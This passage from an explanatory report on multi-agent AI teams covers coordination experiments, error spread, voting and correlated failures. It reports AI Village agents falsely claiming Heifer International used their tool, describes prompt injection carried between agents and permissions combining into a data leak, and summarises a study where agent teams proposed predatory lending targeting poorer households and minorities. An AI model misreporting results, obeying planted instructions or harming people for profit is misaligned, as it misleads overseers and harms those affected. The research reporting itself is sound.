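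This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's research system, which beat a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic's team of agents could use several times as many tokens. Without them, the advantage should shrink, which is consistent with the 0.2% gain for centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis shows that a team can also win by a wide margin without extra tokens if the work divides well. Kim and colleagues' figures are more relevant to someone with a fixed budget, while Anthropic's result matters more to someone whose single agent has reached its limit and who will pay for a better answer.

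### When one agent holds the decisive fact

In its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic measured what happens when facts are scattered across a group. Four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two properties, and voted on which to choose. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents held should have led the group to the better one. Psychologists use the same kind of task with people and call it a hidden profile.

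Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

So the models could reason well about the evidence once it was in one place, but the groups failed because they did not bring it together in discussion. Anthropic compares this with human groups, where discussion converges on what everyone already knows. People either never mention a fact only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. Telling agents to defer to a lone dissenter would be a risky fix, because another of Anthropic's experiments found that many models are too ready to believe a source that keeps lying.

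The task is designed as a worst case, since the shared facts favor the wrong answer. An orchestrator that collected every fact before deciding would probably do better than a free discussion. But a team can't tell in advance which of its jobs are like this. The supplier job was, because the shared evidence indicated that supplier 12 complied and only one agent had reason to ask about its third plant.

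### When agents build on each other's work

The swarms that Anthropic asked to build a fantasy game had a different problem, because each agent's code had to fit with everyone else's. Anthropic tested swarms of 10 to 80 agents, using five models from successive generations. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, and how many of them the swarm merged, and it measured how much the agents worked on the same files.

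The oldest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, coordinated very badly, and they did worse in larger swarms. In 12 hours, 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both swarms completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged most of its changes while also sharing a relatively large amount of code.

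That is real progress within about one generation of models. But the games were still poor. A high rate of merged changes shows only that the pieces fitted together, so anyone who judges a team by how smoothly it runs could miss poor results.

### The AI Village

The AI Village comes closer than 12-hour experiments to showing what happens to a team over months. The project, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents from several companies a shared goal, a group chat and a computer each. It began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day. Their goals have included running merchandise shops, raising money for charity and reducing global poverty. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

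Each agent has to update its memory file after 40 actions, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. This process tends to keep conclusions but drop doubts about them. A note that something "might be fixed" can turn into a note that it is fixed, and other agents then plan around it. The agents write plenty of onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they seldom read them and end up relearning the same lessons. Giving them a way to search the Village's history made little difference.

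Group discussion also made the work bigger. When the agents could ask people to do tasks in the physical world, one proposed a scavenger hunt, and the others praised the idea and added to it. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, a relay across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard, and it failed because it had grown too big. Kozobarich notes that each addition made sense given the one before. In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors.

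In the worst case, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply in memory as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were falsely telling other organisations that Heifer's staff used it to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

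The Village has no control group, so it can't show that one agent would have done better. A single agent also loses doubts when it summarises its memory. But it would not have had colleagues to call its scavenger hunt brilliant or repeat the claim about Heifer back to it.

### A shop with a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In the first phase, a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. It gave discounts, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and added two more agents.

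One of them was a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which cost the shop more than discounts do. It turned down over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents supported it until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

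The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic suspects this was despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, and a manager like that adds an approval step but little extra judgment.

The second new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. It worked well, and many of its products made a profit. It had its own tools and a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic also credits a simpler change, making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the models, tools and instructions changed along with the team, nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, Clothius looks like a better use of a second agent than the manager does.

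### What the sceptics now accept

Ten months after telling people not to build teams of agents, Yan (2026) revised that view in *Multi-Agents*. Yan reports that Cognition now runs several kinds of team, and that they work when only one agent writes and the others read, review or advise.

The most successful arrangement pairs Devin with a reviewing agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. These figures need some caution because Yan gives no false-alarm rate and Cognition sells the product. Surprisingly, the reviewer works best when it shares no context with Devin, which goes against Yan's earlier advice to share everything. He explains that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that an agent that has worked for hours has a lot of clutter in its context. A reviewer that starts fresh can also question an instruction that Devin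 accepted. Devin still needs its full history to decide which of the reported bugs to fix.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger jobs, though this took more work than the company expected. The managing agents gave overly detailed orders about code they did not know well, and assumed their subagents had the same information they did. Subagents did not pass on discoveries that affected other subagents' work, which Yan thinks is because nothing in their training had required it. He still considers loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction".

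The year's large coding projects are an obvious counterexample, since many agents wrote code at the same time, but Yan replies that such projects have a simple test of success that most real software lacks. A test suite lets agents make decisions separately because it can expose clashes between those decisions that might otherwise reach the customer.

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 coordinated far better than earlier models, as Yan had predicted models eventually would. This weakens the sceptics' case, but single agents are also improving, which strengthens it because a stronger single agent leaves less for a team to add. Kim and colleagues found that all five structures improved as models got stronger, with no sign that gains accelerate among the strongest models. The strongest models they tested are now more than a year old, and repeating the study with current ones, at realistic budgets, would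 be very useful.

### What falling prices change

A team uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent, but the extra expense may be temporary. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the same rate applied to agents, in about six months a team would cost what a single agent costs today, and in about 13 months it would cost what a chat costs today.

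The estimate may not apply to long agent jobs, because it comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, where a computer can mark the answer. Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. The fall also slows over time. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of achieving a given score drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

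Buyers may also spend the savings on better models. Yan reports that popular use has shifted from mid-sized models to large ones, and that rising use has raised costs. One response is to mix strong and cheap models in a team, but it isn't clear where the strong one should go. Cursor saved a great deal by using a strong planner and cheaper workers, but on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The results probably differ because Cursor's planner settled the hard questions in its instructions, whereas a subagent searching the web has to judge each page itself. Cognition tried letting a cheap model call on a stronger one when it got stuck, but found that the cheap model was bad at noticing when it was stuck.

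Falling prices make the single agent cheaper too, so the team still costs nearly four times as much, although the difference in dollars shrinks.

### A test for when a team pays

A team is worth its extra cost when

V × (p_team − p_single) > C_team − C_single

Here V is the value of getting the job right, including any harm avoided, p is the chance of a right result, and C is the full cost, including the time people spend checking. Suppose a single agent costs $5 and succeeds half the time, while a team costs $20 and succeeds 60% of the time. The extra ten percentage points cost $15, so the team is the better choice only when V is more than $150. If token prices fall 13-fold, that threshold drops to about $12.

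People's time does not get cheaper at that rate. If the team's output takes an extra half hour to check, at $40 an hour, the job has to be worth $350 to justify using the team at today's token prices, and still about $210 after the fall. Where the team is less likely to succeed than a single agent, as in PlanCraft, it isn't worth using at any token price.

The hard part is estimating the two probabilities, and the best way to do it is to run both arrangements on 20 or so past jobs with known answers. The single agent should get as many tokens in total as the team, either over several attempts or by clearing its context when it fills up. Otherwise the trial mostly measures the benefit of using more tokens.

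When there are no past jobs to try, the assignments are a good guide to whether to use several agents. If the orchestrator can write all of them before any subagent starts, the work probably divides. If the third assignment depends on the result of the second, the steps have to be done in order, and one agent should do them all. If two subagents would have to make matching choices, such as a visual style or the meaning of an ambiguous rule, one agent should make those choices before the others begin, or do all the writing itself.

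Only part of the supplier job can be divided. The 40 sets of documents are easy to split among subagents, but the suppliers also trade with one another, and no subagent can see those links from its own five sets. A better design would have each subagent fill in the same form for each of its suppliers, listing each plant, what its certificate covers and where the supplier buys its coated parts. One agent would then read all 40 forms, which fit easily in a single context window, and write the report. That agent would see supplier 12's uncertified third plant and supplier 33's brackets together.

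## How errors spread through a team, and what stops them

Even when a job divides well, the result can be wrong because one subagent makes a mistake that no later agent detects. How likely this is depends on how often agents err, what each handoff leaves out, and whether the agents that check the work make the same mistakes as the agents that did it.

### From a misread instruction to a finished report

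Suppose the solvent rule covers parts delivered after 1 July, but the orchestrator writes only "parts from 1 July onward" in its assignments. The subagent responsible for suppliers 21 to 25 takes this to mean parts made after that date. Supplier 23 coated a large batch of brackets with the banned solvent in May and will deliver them in August. The subagent finds the batch, correctly notes the May date, and decides that the rule doesn't apply.

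The agent's handoff reads "Supplier 23: no parts in scope, complies". The orchestrator has the text of the rule but has never seen supplier 23's production schedule, so it can't check this claim. It could ask for details, but the answer is short, definite and in the requested format, so it has no reason to. It adds supplier 23 to the list of cleared suppliers. The last agent attaches the production schedule as the source and confirms that the batch dates from May.

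The manager receives a table of 40 suppliers, each with a verdict and a source. No tool failed and no program crashed. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing teams of agents, runs that produce wrong results often finish without such failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a pipeline of agents gave a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

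This error was easiest to stop at the beginning. Quoting the rule in the assignment would probably have prevented it. If the handoff had included the reason, "exempt because made in May", the orchestrator could have caught the error, because it had the rule. The handoff omitted the reason, so from then on only an agent that opened both the rule and the schedule could find the error.

### The arithmetic of unchecked parts

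If a result has n parts, each part is wrong with probability p, and any wrong part spoils the whole, then the chance of a spoiled result is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten parts and a 5% error rate, the chance of a spoiled result is about 40%. If a checker catches 80% of the errors before the parts go into the result, the effective error rate falls to 1% and the chance of a spoiled result falls to about 10%. For the 40 suppliers, the chance is 87% without the checker and 33% with it.

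The same formula applies to steps in a sequence. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, consider an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. It completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time.

These figures are too pessimistic for much real work. An agent may notice an early mistake later, and a report with one wrong row can still be useful. The formula also assumes errors are independent, which matters a lot when the team relies on checking or voting.

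The 80% figure calls for the most caution, because a checker's catch rate depends on what it can see. The last agent in the supplier team might catch nearly every missing source but have no chance of catching the misread date.

### How a claim becomes a consensus

The misreading about supplier 23 went straight from one subagent into the report. If the agents had talked to one another in rounds, it could also have spread among them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through teams built with six common frameworks. They count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. If s_i(t) is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t, their model for the next round is

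s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · f_i(t)

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, and f_i is the chance that an agent without the claim picks it up. An agent picks it up if at least one of the colleagues it reads convinces it:

f_i(t) = 1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))

The product runs over those colleagues, and β is the chance that one colleague who holds the claim passes it on. For decentralised teams, the best fit was β = 0.37. An agent that reads one colleague who holds the false claim therefore adopts it 37% of the time. If three colleagues hold the claim, the chance rises to 75%, even when all three got it from the same source and their agreement adds no evidence.

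Agents hardly ever dropped a claim once they had adopted it. The fitted drop rate, δ, was at most 0.025 in the four structures Xie and colleagues report, and zero in the centralised one. By the end, the claim had reached between 82% and 100% of the agents.

A small error tends to grow at first if

β · ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the communication structure, measures how strongly messages feed back into the team. It is 3 for four agents that all read one another. For such a team, the left side would be 1.11, more than 40 times the fitted δ. With δ this low, almost any team whose agents reply to one another meets the condition. The condition gives no warning about a pipeline in which messages only run forward, though. There ρ is zero, yet an error at the first stage can still reach every later one.

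A designer could try to lower β by making agents more reluctant to accept colleagues' claims, or by cutting links between agents. That would also slow the spread of true discoveries, which the supplier team already has too few ways to pass on. Raising δ looks more promising, because it means giving agents a reason to abandon false claims, such as access to the original documents.

Xie and colleagues add a software layer that reads the agents' messages, tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one spreads. Without changing the communication structure, the layer kept the false claim from prevailing at the end of at least 89% of runs. Their definition of an error relies on a reference answer or evidence the agent already has, so the result may not carry over to work that has neither.

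They also found that errors at well-connected agents do more damage. In the supplier team, the orchestrator sent the ambiguous phrase "from 1 July onward" to all eight subagents. One misread it, but the other seven could have made the same mistake.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues compared team structures on equal token budgets. With a single agent as the baseline of 1, they report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones.

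The 17-fold figure, like the other large ones, is an estimate of how much extra work agents do because of failures in coordination, based on the tokens in the record of a run. Independent teams can't fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks. Independent teams failed on 63%. When Kim and colleagues divide a team's failure rate by the single agent's, they get ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3.

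The larger figures also did little to predict performance. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the coefficient for error amplification was 0.014 (p = 0.658), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that overhead and inefficiency better explain the differences between structures.

But the regression was a weak test because Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per structure across all six benchmarks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between structures. Amplification had a detectable negative effect where single agents scored well, but the same problem makes that hard to interpret. The claim that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a team will be wrong.

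Kim and colleagues' counts of each kind of error are more useful to a designer. Single agents failed to use a fact established earlier in 16–25% of cases, and centralised teams in 8%. Logical contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9%. Numerical errors that built up over several steps fell much less, from 21–24% to 18%, probably because an orchestrator can spot a contradiction between two messages just by reading them, but has to redo a calculation to find an error in it.

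Adding direct channels between subagents, as hybrid teams do, did not bring further improvement. Numerical errors rose to 26% in these teams, and 12% of cases involved misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, compared with 2% in centralised teams.

### Which failures decide the outcome

The standard list of ways in which teams fail is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it by analysing 150 traces closely with human experts, and then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

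| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Withholding information, not asking for clarification, ignoring a colleague's input |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, checking incorrectly |

One of their examples resembles supplier 23. An agent that handles a phone knows that the login name must be a phone number, but doesn't tell the agent in charge, which keeps trying an email address and doesn't ask why it fails. The job fails even though each agent does something reasonable given what it knows.

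Shares like these show which failures are common, but a common failure may do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to more recent models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs but also in 59% of its successful ones, so they may be a normal part of exploring. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, the clearest difference. Part of that gap is circular, because if a wrong answer passes a check, the check was wrong by definition.

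The failure labels are also less reliable than the percentages make them look. In *MAESTRO*, language models used as judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on the type of failure.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how agents interact during discussions. The agents answered questions in areas such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics, read one another's answers, and revised their own over several rounds. The teams got 3,543 of 7,300 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues classified the 3,211 failed discussions that lasted more than one round.

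A failure to recover from an earlier mistake appeared in 94.9% of the failed discussions, and a faulty consensus in 83.4%. These rates alone are weak evidence, since any discussion that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover from something. The comparison with 500 successful discussions is stronger evidence, because the model that labelled the errors was not given the outcome of each discussion. At least one error appeared in 91% of the successful discussions. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%.

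Agents then agreed too early in 71% of the failed discussions, compared with 20% of the successful ones. They stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed discussions, compared with 8% of the successful ones. The misreading of "from 1 July onward" is an error of this kind. Every fact about supplier 23 was correct, so more fact-checking would not have exposed the error.

Problems often began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. They then made fewer reasoning errors but agreed too early more often. Agents also grew more confident during the discussion even when they were wrong, so an orchestrator can't rely on a subagent's stated confidence.

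Discussion still helped on balance. About 61% of discussions began with a wrong majority, and about a third of those ended with the right answer. Of the discussions that began with a correct majority, only about one in eleven ended with a wrong answer. The exception was the ethics questions, where discussion made more answers wrong than it corrected.

A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of discussions and lost to the majority in 13.5%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar case in which mutual criticism eliminated a correct minority view.

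Of the changes Pitre and colleagues tested, giving agents access to evidence reduced failures by far the most. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overrode a minority that had the right answer. These results support the idea that documents help agents drop false claims and that additional agents mostly repeat them.

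A team could also try to catch a bad consensus as it forms. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple model to predict premature agreement one round ahead from the pattern of answers, without reading the messages. It predicted 69% of premature agreements, and 60% of its predictions were right. That might be accurate enough to trigger a quick recheck of the evidence, though not to overrule the team.

Their agents debated questions with known answers and mostly ran on small or older open-weight models. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that teams working for days with files and tools may fail in other ways.

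### Voting on every step

Agents that vote without talking can't persuade one another, which removes one route to a false consensus. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 20 disks, so the shortest solution took 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the run.

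Each agent made one move. It received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new positions. Several agents answered the same question separately, and the system kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If each agent is right with probability p, and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

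1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps. This raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from 0.004% to about 99.9%, using slightly more than three answers per step. At the same accuracy, a million-step job would succeed only about a third of the time with a lead of three, but about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The lead a team needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long jobs need only a few more answers per step.

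Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. It was more than 99% accurate on these steps, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system completed every move correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format before counting votes, and had new agents answer instead. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, because a confused agent tends to keep reasoning without making progress. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two agents were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds to settle.

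Most office work lacks the features that made this possible. The agents were given a strategy and only had to carry it out, each step fitted in a short prompt, and correct answers to a step were always identical. When an agent handles many steps at a time, two answers seldom match exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent. In the supplier job, agents could vote on whether a certificate covers a certain plant, but they could hardly vote on a whole report.

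Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If 60% of agents misread "from 1 July onward" in the same way, a vote decided by a lead of three produces the misreading 77% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent.

### When copies fail alike

The 99.9% figure for 1,000 steps assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of every copy of the model making the same mistake. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly then falls to about 37%, and raising the required lead doesn't help because the vote for the wrong answer is unanimous.

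How often copies fail together depends on the task. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 sampled steps of the puzzle, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, even though the steps were nearly uniform.

Anthropic found much more uniformity in open-ended work. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, free to choose any subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, the agents in a swarm each had to make impressive things, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program for drawing realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures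 even though they could talk to one another.

Identical names and titles are harmless, but the same uniformity caused a breakdown when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A single agent doing this might have got its jobs through sooner, but the approach fails when every agent uses it.

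Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will run on different models and have different histories. The subagents in a company's own team may be more alike, since they often share a model and get their assignments from the same orchestrator.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 short jobs in which one agent handed its work to another, to measure how often both agents failed. They scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. When both agents ran on the same small model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the jobs where at least one did.

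Suppose one agent backs up another, and each fails on 5% of jobs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of jobs. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 4.7%, so the backup would prevent almost no failures. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%, assuming that their errors are independent. With an overlap near 90%, the error rate would stay close to 5%.

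The 90% overlap probably overstates how much two copies of a model share blind spots, because the second agent worked from the first one's output and could inherit its mistakes. But switching one agent to a different model significantly reduced the overlap, so the shared model must account for some of it. Using a model from a different company brought no further significant reduction. A team that wants an independent check should run the checker on a different model, but that model may not need to come from a different company.

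Correlated errors can make an unchecked team look more reliable than the formula for independent errors predicts. If ten unchecked parts each have a 5% error rate, independent errors spoil 40% of results. Errors that always fall in the same runs spoil only 5%, and errors that never coincide spoil 50%. But correlated errors also take away much of the benefit of checking and voting.

The usual way to guarantee a team's reliability is to multiply the agents' individual success rates, which is valid only if their failures are independent. A guarantee that assumes nothing about how failures are related is often worthless. For example, if a job has four stages and each succeeds 75% of the time, each stage could fail on a different quarter of the runs. Every run would then fail, so the guaranteed success rate is zero.

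Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often different combinations of agents succeed together, and calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. On one set of four-stage data, going from 10 measurements to 14 raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%. That is still low, but it doesn't depend on an assumption their experiments contradict. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of this overlap can make matters worse, because more data then narrows the estimate around the wrong number.

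### Which colleague to believe

Voting gives every agent's answer the same weight. An agent that works with the same other agents for a while could do better by learning which of them are reliable, and Anthropic tested whether models do this. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It depended on four scripted programs, called scouts, that each reported on part of the situation. One scout was programmed to give false reports at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision.

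The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. Anthropic compared the listener's choices with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it.

Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic concludes that the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that consensus isn't proof, but don't act on this unless prompted. Telling them to track which sources have been wrong might therefore help, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

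Making every agent more suspicious of the others would make groups like those in the hidden-profile experiment even more likely to ignore a lone agent with the decisive fact. An agent needs a reason to trust one colleague more than another, such as a record of past accuracy or a document it can open.

The experiment also made the listener's task easier, because three of the four scouts were honest. Comparing reports exposes a liar only if the honest sources are right. If two scouts made the same mistake, the policy of ignoring any scout that two others contradict would lead the listener to ignore the correct one.

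### Instructions planted from outside

Sometimes the misleading text is deliberate. A web page, an email or a supplier's certificate can contain instructions addressed to AI agents, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It affects single agents too, but in a team, one agent can read the text and a different agent can act on it.

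The reading agent may carry the instruction into its summary. The next agent receives it from another agent on its team, without the surrounding page that might have made it look suspicious. If an agent saves the instruction in shared notes or long-term memory, it can turn up again in later jobs, after the team has lost track of where it came from.

This weakens one of the advantages of splitting up permissions. A subagent that only reads certificates can't send email, but its summary goes to an orchestrator that can direct an agent that can. The harm a malicious certificate could do therefore depends on the combined permissions of all the agents its text can reach.

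Such attacks can be hard to recognise in a trace. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring teams of agents, links planted instructions and corrupted memories to ordinary MAST failures, such as drifting from the task, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. A monitor that looks only for these symptoms might detect a problem but be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary failure. The claim-tracking layer of Xie and colleagues handles accidental and planted errors in the same way, so it can intervene without first telling them apart.

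A standard form for the supplier subagents would help against both, especially if it also had fields for the delivery date and the clause of the rule that each subagent applied. The form would leave little room for a subagent to pass on a planted instruction, and the orchestrator would see that supplier 23 had been cleared based on its production date. The form wouldn't reveal a false date in a supplier's own documents, so someone would still have to check a source the supplier doesn't control.

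## Why individually safe agents can make an unsafe team

The errors in the supplier report came from agents that misread something or left it out. A team can also do harm even when every agent works as intended and has passed its safety tests. A property is compositional if a team has it whenever every member does. Safety is not compositional, so testing each agent separately is not enough to show that the team is safe.

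Developers mostly test agents one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found two exceptions in the system cards that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has some basic tests of what agents can do together, and some cards include Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

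### Two harmless abilities

Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but can't contact anyone outside, and another can email people outside but can't open private files. Neither can leak a file by itself, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. Spera describes a system by its abilities and by rules that say which abilities together produce a further one. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything the set leads to when the rules run until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result. The proof needs only two abilities, a forbidden result and a rule. Let r be reading private files, m sending outside mail, and f a leak of private files:

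{r, m} → f

Then cl({r}) = {r} and cl({m}) = {m}, so each agent is safe on its own. But cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}, so the two agents are unsafe together.

The proof depends on a rule that needs both abilities at once. If every rule needed only one ability, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach, so testing each agent separately would be enough.

The theorem covers what agents are able to do, not whether they would do it, and two agents that always refuse to leak files might never cause a leak. It also doesn't show that teams are more dangerous than single agents, because one agent with both permissions fails the same test. The mistake is to approve the two agents separately and then connect them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades.

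The theorem also doesn't establish how often such combinations occur. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. Such a step can be harmless, like booking a flight after checking both the fare and the visa requirements. So rules of this kind are common, but the figure doesn't measure how often safety fails.

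A company could use the theorem by listing the smallest dangerous combinations of abilities and checking whether a proposed team has every ability in any of them. Spera states that recognising a smallest combination is computationally hard, but the paper's closure algorithm can do it quickly by working out what the combination leads to, then removing one ability at a time to see whether the danger goes away. The harder problems are that there may be very many combinations, and that the check covers only the rules someone has written down. It is easy to leave out a shared folder that lets one agent pass text to another.

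People who misuse AI have exploited the same gap by splitting harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Anderson points out that this also defeats monitoring that follows one agent at a time.

### Ten consulting jobs and two software projects

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study from Anthropic and two partner organisations, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-behaved agents behave worse in a team. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In every task, the most profitable answer conflicted with other people's welfare. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

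Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. Each was themed on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, such as the $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending at Countrywide Financial. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another. A communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent also received the list of roles and was told to simulate the discussion before writing, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between it and the team.

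Seven models from different companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7. The business score used criteria from consulting competitions. The ethics score used criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, so a low ethics score means that a proposal departs from Anthropic's own standard.

The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager divided the work, and coding agents wrote the parts and approved one another's changes. One project was a news recommender for a site where false articles tended to attract more views. The other was a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A program ran the finished software on new data and counted views and false articles for the recommender, and costs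 and missed cases for the sepsis system, so no model had to judge the results.

On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In one consulting task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending within 18 months and said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who extended their loans or paid late fees. In the example Shen and colleagues print, the single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. The team proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, encouraging them to refinance, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. The single agent scored 2 on business and 7 on ethics, while the team scored 5.5 on business and 2.5 on ethics.

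Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Refusals explain only part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal scores close to full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. When single agents wrote the proposal the client had asked for, they averaged 5.75 out of 7.

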